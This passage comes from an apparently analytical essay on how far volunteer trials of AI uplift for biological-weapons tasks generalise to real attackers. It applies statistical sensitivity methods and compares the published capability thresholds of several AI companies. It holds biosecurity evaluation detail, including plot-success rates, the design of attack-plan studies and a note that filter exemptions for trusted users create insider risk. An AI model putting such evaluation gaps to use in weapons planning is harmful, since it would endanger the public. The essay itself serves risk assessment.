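With only two outcomes there is no need to sort anything. Let p be the volunteers' success rate in one group. Attackers can succeed at most Λ times as often, so their rate can't exceed Λp. They must also fail at least 1/Λ times as often, so their failure rate can't drop below (1 − p)/Λ. Both limits have to hold, and the same reasoning applies in the other direction:

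highest success rate = the smaller of Λp and 1 − (1 − p)/Λ

lowest success rate = the larger of p/Λ and 1 − Λ(1 − p)

The limit on successes is the one that matters when success is rare. When success is common, the limit on failures matters instead, and it also keeps the rate from passing 100%.

The lowest possible uplift is the lowest rate with AI minus the highest rate without it. The highest possible uplift is the highest rate with AI minus the lowest without it. For the cell culture task in the trial by Hong and colleagues, with no reweighting, this gives:

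| Λ | Attackers' success with AI | Attackers' success without AI | Uplift in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 68.8% | 55.3% | 13.6 |
| 1.1 | 65.7% to 71.7% | 50.8% to 59.3% | 6.4 to 20.9 |
| 1.2 | 62.6% to 74.0% | 46.3% to 62.7% | −0.1 to 27.7 |
| 1.5 | 53.2% to 79.2% | 36.8% to 70.2% | −16.9 to 42.4 |
| 2 | 37.7% to 84.4% | 27.6% to 77.6% | −40.0 to 56.8 |

The gain could vanish at a Λ of about 1.2, the break-even value that Asiaee and colleagues call the tipping point. Here it is the square root of the ratio between the two failure rates, √(44.7/31.2), because each group's rate has to cover only half of the proportional gap between them. An even smaller Λ, about 1.09, could overturn a claim that uplift is below 20 points.

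### Rare outcomes and the square of Λ

Of the 77 people with AI, 4 completed all three core tasks, against 5 of the 76 without it, a ratio of 0.79. If Λ is 2, attackers' success rate could be anywhere from 2.6% to 10.4% with AI and from 3.3% to 13.2% without it. Dividing the lowest rate with AI by the highest without it gives a ratio of 0.20, and dividing the highest by the lowest gives 3.2. The trial result is then compatible with anything from AI cutting attackers' success rate by four fifths to AI more than tripling it, even before allowing for chance in so few successes.

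The range is this wide because Λ enters twice. For rare outcomes, the highest possible ratio is

Λp₁ ÷ (p₀/Λ) = Λ² × (p₁/p₀)

where p₁ is the volunteers' success rate with AI and p₀ is their rate without it. The lowest is the trial's ratio divided by Λ². A limit of 2 therefore lets the ratio move by a factor of 4 each way, and a limit of 3 by a factor of 9. In percentage points the range looks less alarming. With Λ at 2, uplift on the full workflow lies between −10.6 and 7.1 points, because success stays uncommon whatever happens.

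By the same formula, when success is rare in both groups, the break-even Λ is the square root of the uplift ratio, so a finding with a large ratio would be robust. Righetti's risk model uses a hypothetical trial in which success rose from 1% to 11% among people with science degrees. That gain would disappear only at a Λ of √11, or about 3.3. At a Λ of 2, it would still be at least 3.5 percentage points.

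### How the method performed in simulations

Asiaee and colleagues tested their bounds on simulated data, where they knew the true effect. In the main test, a hidden trait raised the effect from 2 in the trial to 2.25 in the target population. They simulated 1,000 trials of 500 people each and counted how often the bounds contained the true effect.

| Λ | Bounds that contained the true effect | Average width |
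|---|---|---|
| 1.4 | 98% | 1.36 |
| 1.5 | 99% | 1.63 |
| 2 | 100% | 2.76 |

An ordinary confidence interval, which assumes that the two populations respond alike, was 0.80 wide and contained the true value about 70% of the time. Bounds that assumed only that outcomes fall within a limited range always contained the true value, but were 14.6 wide.

Asiaee and colleagues say the method was least demanding with success-or-failure outcomes, because its bounds were narrowest there. That comparison makes the method look better than it is, because an effect on a success rate can only range over 200 percentage points, from −100 to +100. At a Λ of 2, the average width was 0.98, or 98 points. The cell culture range at the same Λ is about as wide.

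The simulations also suggest that the worst case is much worse than what usually happens. In the main test, some outcomes were about 2.3 times as likely in one population as in the other, even after excluding the most extreme 1%. Yet a Λ of 1.5 was enough for the bounds to contain the true value at least 95% of the time. When the hidden trait differed twice as much between the populations, the ratio rose to 5.9, but a Λ of 1.7 was enough. A real difference seldom pushes every outcome in the most damaging direction. But these results depend on the kind of hidden trait the simulation used, and Asiaee and colleagues have not yet applied the method to a real trial.

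### Other limits an analyst could set

Dahabreh, Robins and colleagues (2019), in *Sensitivity analysis using bias functions for studies extending inferences*, ask the analyst to specify differences in average outcomes. Each treatment has its own bias function, which is the average outcome among trial participants minus the average among similar people in the target population. In an uplift trial, the analyst would state how many points higher or lower the volunteers' success rate is than the attackers', once without AI and once with it. Subtracting the first difference from the second gives δ, the amount by which the volunteers' uplift exceeds the attackers'. By definition, the attackers' gain in cell culture is zero when δ equals the volunteers' gain of 13.6 points. The advantage of this method is that someone can be very unsure how competent attackers are and still have a fairly firm view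 of δ.

Their example is a hepatitis C trial run at ten centres. They pretended to have results from only one centre and predicted the drug's effect on blood platelets at another. To choose a range for δ, they looked at how much average platelet counts varied across all ten centres, then tried values from −60 to 60 (in thousands of platelets). The predicted effect changed direction only when δ fell below about −25 or −30.

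Bias functions suit outcomes with no upper or lower limit. Applied to the full workflow, where 5.2% of volunteers with AI succeeded, a difference of 6 points would give attackers a negative success rate. The later method of Dahabreh, Robins and colleagues (2022), in *Global sensitivity analysis for studies extending inferences from a randomized trial*, avoids this by multiplying the odds of success by a factor written e^η:

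attackers' success rate = e^η p / (e^η p + 1 − p)

An η of zero means no difference, and an η of 1 multiplies the odds by about 2.7. The resulting probability always stays between 0% and 100%. The analyst chooses a separate η for each of the two groups.

*Covariate Balancing Sensitivity Analysis for Extrapolating Randomized Trials across Locations* (Nie, Imbens and Wager, 2021) limits how much the hidden trait itself can differ between populations. The frequency of any value of the trait in the target population can differ from its frequency among similar participants by at most a factor of Γ. If the trait fully explains how the two populations differ, their outcomes can also differ by at most a factor of Γ, because outcomes are an average over people with different values of the trait.

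A computer then searches for the weights between 1/Γ and Γ that give the highest and lowest effects. Nie and colleagues narrow the range of effects by requiring the reweighted participants to keep matching the target population on measured traits. If AI helped young people most, for example, the search could not raise the estimate by counting young volunteers more. The requirement therefore prevents the drift in the attacker mix that the sorting algorithm allows. They tried the method on separate trials of a welfare-to-work programme in Los Angeles and Riverside, using each trial's results to predict the effect in the other county. The matching requirement made the bounds noticeably narrower, and they included the effect measured in the other county once Γ was large enough.

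| Method | What the analyst has to judge | When the cell culture gain vanishes |
|---|---|---|
| Asiaee and colleagues | The largest factor by which any outcome's probability may differ | Λ of 1.2 |
| Dahabreh and colleagues, bias functions | Differences in success rates, in points, with and without AI | δ of 13.6 points |
| Dahabreh and colleagues, global analysis | The factor that multiplies the odds of success in each group | 1.34, if the groups shift in opposite directions |
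| Nie and colleagues | The largest factor by which any value of the hidden trait may be more or less common | Depends on how many people AI harms |

### Is it too pessimistic to let the groups shift in opposite directions?

The cell culture gain vanishes at a Λ of 1.2 only if attackers do worse than volunteers when both have AI and better when neither does. This can happen in the model because the shift in each group can vary independently. But many differences between people would shift both groups in the same direction. A careless or frightened attacker would probably do worse with or without AI, and a gifted one would probably do better.

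In the global analysis, η can be anything from −1 to 1. If it is always the same in both groups, uplift on the cell culture task stays between 8.7 and 14.4 points. If the groups shift by the same amount in opposite directions, uplift can be anywhere from −32 to 54 points. Dahabreh and colleagues chose opposite directions in their example, a trial of heart surgery, to represent people joining a trial partly because of how much they stand to gain from the treatment.

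The hidden-trait approach gives another reason to doubt the worst case. If AI never causes anyone to fail who would otherwise have succeeded, then 13.6% of volunteers succeed only because of AI. At a Γ of 2, such people must be at least half as common among attackers, so uplift would be at least 6.8 points. No finite Γ could bring it to zero. If AI also caused 5% of volunteers to fail, the gain could vanish at a Γ of about 1.9. The break-even Γ would fall to 1.2 only if AI caused 31% to fail, meaning that everyone who failed with AI would have succeeded without it. The outcome-shift model does not account for any of this because it treats each group's success rate separately. Even at a Λ of 1.2, it allows a population of attackers in which AI helps nobody.

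But some differences could shift the two groups' results in opposite directions. Attackers with a knowledgeable colleague would do better without AI than the volunteers did. If the model also refused many of their requests, which the trial's models did not do, they would do worse with AI than the volunteers did. If the model refused every request and nothing else differed, attackers would do only as well with AI as without it. This requires a Λ of only 1.44 in the AI group and no shift in the other.

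The trial itself offers weak evidence of opposite shifts. Volunteers one standard deviation above average in prior AI use seemed to do better than average volunteers when working without AI, but worse when working with it. Their estimated failure rate was lower than average by a factor of about 1.2 without AI and higher by about the same factor with it, which is almost exactly the break-even case. This pattern isn't absurd, though chance could easily have produced it.

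The answer depends on which differences the analyst is worried about. Assuming opposite shifts is too pessimistic for differences in general competence, but reasonable for differences in access to help or in the AI model itself. An analyst could report both ranges, or set a separate Λ for each group, which Asiaee and colleagues suggest as an extension.

### How could anyone defend a value of Λ for attackers?

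Asiaee and colleagues recommend looking at how much outcomes differ between people with different measured traits. In the cell culture task, volunteers who scored one standard deviation above average on nonverbal reasoning would succeed about 71% of the time without AI and 80% with it. The average volunteer's failure rates are 1.5 and 1.6 times as high as theirs. If attackers differed from volunteers that much, a Λ of 1.2 would be too small. But uplift would fall only from 13.6 to about 10 percentage points, because success rates would rise both with and without AI.

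Persistence gives a larger figure. If only 32% of attackers were as persistent as the volunteers who attended fully, and the rest did as badly as those who did not, success would fall to about 36% with AI and 31% without it. Allowing for that takes a Λ of about 2.1. At that value the bounds run from −44 to 59 points, although uplift in this scenario is 4.6. (Attendance is a poor measure of persistence, since AI may have affected who kept coming.)

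Comparing sites would be more convincing, because sites can differ in ways that nobody recorded. Asiaee and colleagues, in their omitted-variables paper, list both the bias functions and Nie and colleagues' method as offering no benchmarking. That seems a little harsh on Dahabreh and colleagues, who took their range from the variation between trial centres. Nobody has run the same uplift trial at several sites. Researchers who did could calculate the Λ needed to get from one site's results to another's, and would at least learn how much ordinary volunteers differ between sites.

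Nie and colleagues leave the choice of Γ to experts in the subject, and Dahabreh and colleagues acknowledge that the best way to obtain such judgements remains uncertain. In the novice trial, the median forecasts for the full workflow were too high by a factor of 1.8 without AI and 5.2 with it. Predicting volunteers' results is a different task from judging how attackers differ from volunteers, but people who misjudge volunteers by that much are unlikely to know whether attackers differ from them by a factor of 1.2 or 2.

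None of this evidence supports a Λ below 1.2 for attackers, so without a further assumption, such as that the two groups shift together, the cell culture trial can't establish that AI would help them at all. An upper limit on Λ is even harder to defend, because the differences measured between volunteers could be larger among people who fear arrest. If that fear made every attacker give up, their success rate would be zero, which no finite Λ allows.

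## How are doubts about attackers combined with sampling error?

The Λ bounds treat a trial's success rates as exact, but the rates for the full workflow in Hong and colleagues' trial come from only nine successes. If two more people with AI had succeeded, the uplift ratio would have been 1.18 instead of 0.79. With Λ at 2, the bounds would then have run from 0.30 to 4.7 instead of from 0.20 to 3.2. Bounds computed from a small trial therefore need an allowance for sampling error.

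For rare outcomes, widening the confidence interval roughly accounts for both sampling error and doubts about attackers. The 95% interval for the workflow ratio runs from 0.24 to 2.62. If Λ is 2, the ratio can move by a factor of 4 in either direction, so dividing the lower limit by 4 and multiplying the upper limit by 4 gives 0.06 to 10.5. The trial is then compatible with anything from AI cutting attackers' success by 94% to multiplying it by about ten.

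This makes one of the trial's more reassuring results weaker for attackers. Hong and colleagues conclude from their model of all five tasks that AI probably doesn't multiply success at a typical task by more than 2.62 (the workflow figure is the same by coincidence), but that limit applies to the volunteers. If Λ is 2 and few people succeed at the task, the same model rules out only ratios above about 10.5 for attackers.

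### Covering the true value or the whole set

The range from 0.06 to 10.5 is wider than some purposes require. Whenever the ordinary interval contains the volunteers' true ratio, the stretched one contains the whole identified set, which runs from a quarter of that ratio to four times it. This happens at least 95% of the time. But attackers have only one true ratio, somewhere in that set, and an interval that only needs to cover that ratio can be shorter.

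Imbens and Manski (2004), in *Confidence Intervals for Partially Identified Parameters*, worked out how much shorter the interval can be if it only has to cover the true value rather than the whole identified set. An ordinary 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors each way, which leaves a 2.5% risk of missing at each end. If the identified set is wide, the true value can't be close to both ends of it. If it lies near the top, the interval's lower end will almost never be too high to include it, so the analyst can allow the whole 5% risk at the top, which takes only 1.645 standard errors. Since nobody knows which end the true value is near, the analyst uses 1.645 at both.

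For the workflow result, the 90% interval runs from about 0.28 to 2.20. Dividing the lower end by 4 and multiplying the upper end by 4 gives a 95% interval of 0.07 to 8.8 for the true ratio among attackers.

The shortcut fails when the identified set is very narrow. With Λ barely above 1, the true value is close to both ends at once, and using 1.645 would give a shorter interval than the ordinary one for Λ = 1. Admitting a small doubt about attackers would make the result look more precise. Imbens and Manski avoid this by letting the multiplier c depend on the width of the set:

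interval = (lower bound − c × its standard error) to (upper bound + c × its standard error)

where c solves Φ(c + width / larger standard error) − Φ(−c) = 0.95

Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below x. The value of c is 1.96 when the set has zero width, falls to 1.68 when the set is one standard error wide, and levels off at 1.645 as it widens further.

Stoye (2007), in *More on Confidence Intervals for Partially Identified Parameters*, found that this result implicitly requires the width of the set to be estimated unusually precisely when that width is near zero, which often isn't the case. This problem doesn't affect the workflow ratio, because on a logarithmic scale the width of its identified set depends only on Λ, which the analyst chooses. Stoye confirms that the method works when the width is known.

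Imbens and Manski say the choice between the two intervals depends on the application. An interval that covers the true value is enough for a question about a single population of attackers, but someone who thinks there are several populations, each at a different place in the set, has a reason to cover the whole set. Both intervals have 95% coverage only if Λ is at most 2.

### What a larger trial would shrink

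Λ accounts for slightly more than half of the distance from 0.06 to 10.5 on a logarithmic scale, and sampling error accounts for the rest. The table shows what would happen if a larger trial had found the same success rates.

| People in the trial | 95% interval for the ratio if attackers respond like volunteers | Interval covering the whole identified set, with Λ at 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 153 (actual) | 0.24 to 2.62 | 0.06 to 10.5 |
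| 1,530 | 0.53 to 1.18 | 0.13 to 4.7 |
| 15,300 | 0.70 to 0.90 | 0.17 to 3.6 |
| No sampling error | 0.79 | 0.20 to 3.2 |

The first tenfold increase in participants more than halves the top of the range. The next has much less effect, and however large the trial, the range in the right-hand column always includes everything from 0.20 to 3.2. In the middle column, a large trial could be misleading. With 15,300 people, it would seem to show that AI reduces attackers' success by at least 10%, but a Λ of about 1.13 would be enough to make the ratio 1.

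Asiaee and colleagues found the same pattern in separate simulations, where unmeasured differences made the trial's estimate wrong for the target population. With 200 people in the trial, an ordinary confidence interval contained the true effect about half the time. With 5,000 people, it did so less than 10% of the time, because the interval had narrowed around the wrong value. Their bounds kept roughly the same width and nearly always contained the true effect. They have not yet derived intervals that add sampling error to those bounds. Stretching the confidence interval by Λ² is a workable substitute only when the outcome is rare and the trial has not been reweighted.

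A better statistical method doesn't remove the part that remains either. In *Post-Progression Treatment Regimes and the Limits of Cross-Trial Survival Transport*, Felizzi and Paracha (2026) simulated cancer trials and used them to predict a drug's benefit in places where patients received different treatment after their disease had progressed. All four adjustment methods they tried, including a machine-learning one, overstated the benefit by 0.6 to 1.0 months in one such comparison. When later treatment was the same, none was off by more than about 0.2 months. The trial data didn't include information about later treatment in the other place. Until somebody publishes that information, Felizzi and Paracha advise researchers to report a set of effects across the plausible target populations.

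Recruiting different kinds of people can reduce uncertainty that a larger sample of the same kind would leave. In *Generalizing Couple-Randomized Trials Under Limited Overlap and Missing Partner Linkage*, Hait (2026) used real survey data and simulated outcomes to study a health programme for couples. The trial enrolled only couples in which at least one partner had diabetes, which left the average effect on blood pressure for all couples uncertain by 2.93 mmHg. Better data on which people in the survey were married to each other narrowed the range to 2.38 mmHg. Adding 300 couples without diabetes to the trial narrowed it to 0.28 mmHg, though that result relies on a fitted model of how effects vary between couples. By analogy, adding a few hundred trained biologists to an uplift study would probably reduce the uncertainty in its estimate more than adding thousands of novices. The biologists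 would still be volunteers, though, so the doubt that Λ represents would remain.

### Putting probabilities on the unknowns

Some analysts would rather have probabilities than bounds. A Bayesian analysis starts with a prior, which is a probability distribution stating what the analyst believes before seeing the data, and updates it into a posterior. For uplift, it could run as a simulation:

1. Draw success rates for each type of volunteer, with and without AI, that fit the trial's results.
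2. Draw an attacker mix from a distribution based on expert judgement, such as a Dirichlet.
3. Draw a bias, meaning the amount by which attackers' uplift differs from that of volunteers of the same type.
4. Calculate average uplift among attackers, and repeat all four steps thousands of times.

The middle 95% of the results, called a credible interval, reflects sampling error and both doubts about attackers. Zou, Schwartz and colleagues (2026), in *Bayesian Propensity Score Predictive Inference for Extending Trial Findings to Target Populations*, do something similar for a 150-person trial of depression care after heart attacks and related conditions. They give random weights to the patients in a large health database because they are uncertain about the makeup of the population it represents. But they have records of actual patients to weight, and they assume the measured traits capture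 every relevant difference, which removes step 3.

The difficulty is that steps 2 and 3 never learn anything from the trial. Let v stand for the volunteers' success rates and a for the attacker mix and the bias. Bayes' rule then gives

p(v, a | data) = p(v | data) × p(a | v)

The data appear only in the first factor, so the second stays as the analyst specified it, however large the trial. *Robust Bayesian Inference for Set-Identified Models* (Giacomini and Kitagawa, 2020) calls the prior on v revisable and the prior on a, given v, unrevisable.

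*Parameter Restrictions for the Sake of Identification* (2020) points out that we can still learn something indirectly when the data limit what the unknown part could be. If 90% of volunteers in a trial succeeded with AI, for example, attackers' success rate with AI could be at most 10 points higher. But this only rules out impossible values. At the low success rates of the full workflow, it does very little to limit how much higher the attackers' rate could be, which is what matters for risk.

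### Two experts with opposed mixes

In the earlier example, expert A thought most attackers had no science degree, and expert B thought most had PhDs. Average uplift is 1.7 points under A's mix and 13.5 under B's. An analyst who can't choose between the two mixes gives each one a probability of 50%.

No uplift trial will change the 50% probability of B's mix. The two experts disagree only about who the attackers are, so they make the same prediction about the volunteers, and any given result is as likely under A's mix as under B's. Evidence about attackers could change the probability. Under A's mix, about 9% of attackers have one of the science degrees in Righetti's model, and under B's about 78% do. If investigators identified one new attacker at random and that person had such a degree, the probability of B's mix would rise from 50% to 89%.

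The analyst's average is 7.6 points. The analyst would also give a 50% chance that uplift exceeds 10 points, which is just the weight given to B. A range from 1.7 to 13.5 contains less information, but it doesn't depend on a made-up weight.

Averaging hides even more of the possible error when there are many unknowns. Suppose four hidden traits could each shift uplift by up to 10 points either way. The total error could then be anywhere from −40 to 40 points, reaching those extremes if all four push in the same direction. An analyst who treats each error as equally likely to be anywhere in its range, and the four as independent, would get a 95% credible interval of about −22 to 22. That interval is only slightly more than half as wide because independent errors tend to cancel. But nobody has evidence that these four are independent. Careless attackers might also be impatient and bad at using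 AI, in which case the errors could add up.

*Bayesian and Frequentist Inference in Partially Identified Models* (Moon and Schorfheide, 2012) shows that the gap between the approaches persists in large samples. The usual Bayesian intervals leave out parts of the estimated identified set, while confidence intervals extend past its edges. The workflow result illustrates this if Λ stays at 2 and the analyst treats every factor between a quarter and four as equally likely on a logarithmic scale.

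| People in the trial | 95% confidence interval for the true ratio | 95% credible interval |
|---|---|---|
| 153 | 0.07 to 8.8 | 0.11 to 5.6 |
| 15,300 | 0.18 to 3.5 | 0.21 to 3.0 |

In the larger trial, the credible interval of 0.21 to 3.0 fits inside the identified set of 0.20 to 3.2 because the prior treats the extremes as improbable. That may be sensible, but readers who see only the credible interval could easily think that the data from 15,300 people excluded those extremes.

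### Reporting results over a set of priors

Robust Bayesian analysis is a compromise in which the analyst uses a single prior for whatever the trial can inform and a set of priors for the rest, then reports how the answer varies across the set. Giacomini and Kitagawa allow any prior within the identified set for the part the trial can't inform. A computer draws success rates that fit the trial, calculates the lower and upper bounds for each draw, and summarises them. Hait does this for the couples, reporting the average of each bound, the 2.5th percentile of the lower bound and the 97.5th percentile of the upper bound.

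The method can also give a range for the probability that AI raises attackers' success. Hong and colleagues fitted a Bayesian model to the trial and estimated a 78% chance that AI raises success on the three core tasks for people like the volunteers. For attackers, the probability is at least the chance that the entire identified set lies above a ratio of 1, and at most the chance that any of it does. The figures here approximate the model's published results with a lognormal curve.

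| Λ | Probability that AI raises attackers' success on the core tasks |
|---|---|
| 1 | 78% |
| 1.1 | 56% to 92% |
| 1.2 | 35% to 97% |
| 1.5 | 3% to more than 99% |

An analyst who believes that Λ is at most 1.1 can still say that AI is more likely to help than not, whatever the direction of the bias, but not one who thinks Λ could be as high as 1.2.

Giacomini and Kitagawa also propose a measure of how much of a result's precision comes from the unrevisable prior. They divide the width of the ordinary credible interval by the width of the robust one and subtract the result from 1. For the actual workflow trial with Λ at 2, the ordinary interval is 0.11 to 5.6 and the robust one is roughly 0.06 to 10.5, so on a logarithmic scale the prior accounts for about a quarter of the precision. The share can be much larger. When they reanalysed a standard model of how monetary policy affects the economy,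 every 90% robust interval they reported included zero. Under the weakest assumptions, the usual Bayesian results had mostly reflected the choice of prior.

Allowing every possible prior brings back the full width of the bounds, which may be more doubt than anyone has. *Estimation under Ambiguity* (Giacomini, Kitagawa and Uhlig, 2019) argues that a single prior and complete ambiguity can both misdescribe what a researcher knows, and proposes a framework in between. With experts A and B, the analyst might be unwilling to give B a weight of exactly 50% but confident that the weight should be between 30% and 70%. Average uplift then lies between 5.3 and 10.0 points, and the chance that uplift exceeds 10 points lies between 30% and 70%. The analyst still has to defend the limits of 30% and 70%, but this is easier than defending exactly 50%.

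### Showing everything in one table

If a published estimate gives a separate interval for each combination of attacker mix and Λ, readers can apply their own views. The illustrative table below uses the invented trial with the same success rates but ten times as many volunteers (2,000, of whom 80% have no training). Each cell is an approximate 95% interval for average uplift among attackers, in percentage points, with Λ applied separately to trained and untrained people. The claim being tested is that average uplift is below 30 points.

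| Attackers with training | Λ = 1 | Λ = 1.2 | Λ = 1.5 | Λ = 2 | Break-even Λ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 11 to 17 | 4 to 24 | −6 to 32 † | −18 to 45 ‡ | 1.41 |
| 50% | 15 to 25 | 5 to 32 † | −9 to 42 ‡ | −26 to 53 ‡ | 1.14 |
| 70% | 17 to 31 † | 6 to 39 ‡ | −12 to 48 ‡ | −32 to 59 ‡ | None |

† The interval extends above 30 points, but a large enough trial with the same success rates could bring it below 30.
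‡ The interval would extend above 30 points however large the trial was.

The break-even line runs diagonally between the unmarked cells and the marked ones. If attackers' training is similar to the volunteers', the claim holds until Λ reaches 1.41. If half the attackers are trained, it holds only until Λ reaches 1.14, and if 70% are, sampling error alone puts it in doubt even when Λ is 1. A funder can also use the marks to decide what to support. A bigger trial is worth funding for three of the cells, while the six marked ‡ need better evidence about attackers.

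The line would fall somewhere else for a different claim. In this example, the claim that AI helps attackers at all depends very little on the mix, because the bottom of the interval reaches zero at a Λ of about 1.3 in every row. An analyst who wanted a single number could assign a probability to each row and column and average the cells. Publishing the table first would let readers see how much that number depends on the probabilities chosen.

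## Does uncertainty about attackers change decisions about AI models?

AI companies publish capability thresholds in advance and strengthen their safeguards when a model reaches one. For biological and chemical weapons, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google each specify which kinds of attackers' uplift counts toward the threshold.

The "High" threshold in OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) concerns "novice" actors, defined as "anyone with a basic relevant technical background". *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI announced a rewrite in August because the framework no longer fits the systems the company is building. OpenAI was still applying the framework in September, according to its *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra.

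The version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) that took effect on 8 July has two thresholds. One covers known weapons and "individuals or groups with basic technical backgrounds (e.g., undergraduate STEM degrees)". The other covers novel weapons and well-resourced teams, such as one with millions of dollars and recent PhDs from top programmes. The April version of Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) covers "low to medium resourced actors".

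| | Attackers named | Compared with | Help that counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Novices with a basic technical background | Tools available in 2021 | Enables them to create known threats |
| Anthropic, known weapons | Individuals or groups with a basic technical background | Not specified | Significantly helps them make or obtain weapons and deploy them |
| Anthropic, novel weapons | Well-resourced teams | For example, the best AI models of 2023 | Replaces scarce, world-leading specialists |
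| Google | Low to medium resourced actors | No generative AI | Adds expected harm at severe scale |

A biologist with a PhD who wants to make a known virus fits neither of Anthropic's definitions well, because they have more than a basic background but aren't trying to invent anything. Anthropic's filters screen their requests too, so the gap affects the company's testing more than it affects who gets blocked.

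### What naming a type settles

When a definition names one type of attacker, companies that follow it estimate uplift as if every attacker were that type. With the success rates Righetti assumed, AI raises the chance of success by 10 percentage points for people with STEM bachelor's degrees. A company that follows Anthropic's first definition would therefore use an uplift of 10 points, even though the average is 3.3 points under the mix of attackers implied by Righetti's model and would be 20 if every attacker had a PhD.

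This rule has practical advantages. Researchers know whom to recruit, and outsiders can check whether they did. Nobody has to ask experts about the education of future attackers, and a company can't pick a convenient mix after seeing the results. But the calculation leaves out help to anyone outside the definition and the number of people who might try. The rule also doesn't limit unmeasured differences between attackers and volunteers. OpenAI's *Preparing for future AI capabilities in biology* acknowledges that the company's assessments rest on "hard-to-test assumptions" about how people would build biological weapons.

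A definition can also name a type of attacker without specifying how many of them a model must help. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a commentary on the 2025 version, criticizes OpenAI's threshold because it could mean enabling 0.01% of novices or all of them. For the 20 million STEM graduates in Righetti's model, that could mean 2,000 people or all 20 million.

Google's phrase "low to medium resourced" is less specific about education, because a postdoctoral researcher and a school leaver can both have little money. If the phrase puts no limit on training, average uplift could be anywhere from 0.9 to 20 points on Righetti's figures. Google also refers to expected harm, which depends on how many people try, how much AI helps each of them, and how much damage they do.

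The thresholds for cyberattacks don't depend on who the attacker is. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra reached its "Critical" cyber threshold, meaning that, with the right tools and access, the model can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. When a model carries out most of a task, the user's skill matters less. If AI gave everyone in Righetti's model a 40% chance of laboratory success, uplift would be 20 percentage points for PhDs and 39.9 for people without a science degree. The mix of attackers could then change the average uplift by a factor of two at most, compared with a factor of 22 under his original figures.

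### Should trials recruit novices or experts?

One argument for focusing on novices is that they far outnumber experts. If one person in a million were willing to attempt mass murder, regardless of education, the 220 million people without biology PhDs in Righetti's model would include 220 of them, while the 150,000 with PhDs would probably include none. START's record of the deadliest lone offenders also supports this focus, since only one of them is known to have had an advanced education.

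*A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models*, by researchers at Amazon and the firm Nemesys Insights, adds two reasons for leaving experts out of trials. (CBRN stands for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear.) The first is that experts can already plan an attack without AI, so including them would supposedly inflate the measured effect. The second is that most company frameworks focus on people newly enabled by a model, which excludes experts.

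The first reason is wrong if researchers assign AI access at random, because experts would then be in both groups and their existing abilities would cancel out. Including experts who would succeed without AI would lower the average percentage-point uplift, since AI can't raise their success rate. The second reason describes the frameworks accurately, but the frameworks may still name the wrong people.

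Those who would rather study experts note that some past attackers had scientific training. Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese sect that released sarin on the Tokyo subway in 1995, had members with graduate degrees in science, and the FBI concluded that a senior biodefence researcher carried out the 2001 anthrax attacks in the United States. Those who favour this approach also argue that experts will benefit from a new model first, because they know what to ask and can recognise a wrong answer. By the time a trial shows that novices can complete a difficult workflow, people with partial training may have been using similar models for years.

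*Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* suggests that people with basic university training may gain more from AI than novices, that experts in neighbouring fields may use it to fill gaps in their knowledge, and that specialists will mostly gain speed and help with troubleshooting. It also describes junior researchers who completed gene-editing experiments with CRISPR-GPT, an AI system that plans such work, though their success alone doesn't show how much the system helped. Insiders are a separate worry because they can bypass verification and monitoring. This matters for Anthropic, which exempts some trusted users from its filters.

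Both historical attacks happened without AI, so they show that trained people can be dangerous but not that AI would make those people much more dangerous. The argument about timing is plausible but untested, because no trial has compared trained biologists' laboratory work with and without AI.

In Righetti's AI scenario, people with STEM bachelor's degrees, who are neither complete novices nor experts, account for about 67% of the additional successes. People without a science degree account for 21% and PhDs for 12%. PhDs would account for most of the additional harm only if each of their successes did more than about seven times as much damage as anyone else's. If AI didn't encourage anyone new to try, that threshold would fall to three and a half times.

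Suppose, using the same figures, that an earlier model doubled PhDs' success rate and helped no one else. Successful attempts would rise by 76%, because PhDs account for about three-quarters of the successes without AI. A trial of people without PhDs would miss this increase, because it would correctly find no uplift among its participants. The increase would be much smaller than the roughly sevenfold rise in the full scenario, but it could come years earlier. The advocates of expert trials seem right on this point, and a small study of experts would provide a useful warning even if most attackers are novices.

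### A threshold study and its volunteers

Researchers using the threshold exceedance framework recruit people whose training falls between a minimum and a maximum. For biology, the minimum is one college-level course in a relevant subject such as microbiology, and the maximum is an unfinished degree in biology or a related field, or equivalent experience. The framework excludes people below the minimum on the untested assumption that they couldn't act on a model's guidance. It also excludes people who have completed a biology degree, even though Anthropic's example of a basic technical background would include them.

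The Amazon study invited more than 7,000 people and got 527 usable participants across the four kinds of weapon. Each wrote an attack plan as an assigned character, which for biology was a lone extremist with $7,500. One group used AI from the start, another never used it, and a third wrote a plan without AI and revised it with AI on a second day. Subject experts then graded the plans without knowing which had involved AI. Playing a character gives everyone the same target and budget, but it can't make a student as patient or skilled as a real attacker.

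To meet the main test, AI has to improve at least one measure of plan quality by 10% of that measure's scale, for both new and revised plans, and both improvements have to be statistically significant after correction for the number of comparisons. Only the radiological plans met this test. Amazon responded by training the model against the kinds of help it had given and updating its content filters, and the revised model no longer exceeded the thresholds. So a trial of volunteers changed a decision without anyone estimating the mix of attackers.

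The rule limits who can take part but doesn't specify how many participants should come from each end of the range, so the mix depends on who answers the invitation. Suppose people who have taken a single course gain 4 points from AI, while students close to finishing a degree gain 14. If 30% of the participants are advanced students, average uplift is 7 points and the model stays below a 10-point threshold. If 70% are, the average is 11 and the model exceeds it. The average reaches the threshold when advanced students make up 60% of the sample.

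A second problem is that requiring statistical significance makes uncertainty count in favour of release, because a small or noisy study is more likely to leave a model below the threshold. Someone worried about attackers might prefer the opposite test, which would clear a model only if the top of the interval were below 10 points.

Another test, of reliability, takes its thresholds directly from the record of past attackers. In a database of past plots, 23 of 89 biological plots with an apparent intent to release an agent led to its use, so the researchers set the threshold for successful delivery at 26%. Technical graders gave the AI-assisted biology plans an average chance of success of 7%, and operational graders gave them 25%; the framework uses the lower figure. For radiological weapons, only 3 of 42 plots led to use, so the threshold was 7%, and the radiological plans averaged 23%.

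The biology plans' 7% would have met the radiological threshold. The threshold is easiest to exceed where past attackers usually failed, and the radiological rate is based on only three successes, so sampling error alone means it could be anywhere from about 1.5% to 19%. The plans' 23% would exceed even the top of that range. Because the test uses only plans written with AI, it shows how good the graders thought those plans were, but not how much AI had improved them.

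### Which conclusions depend most on the mix?

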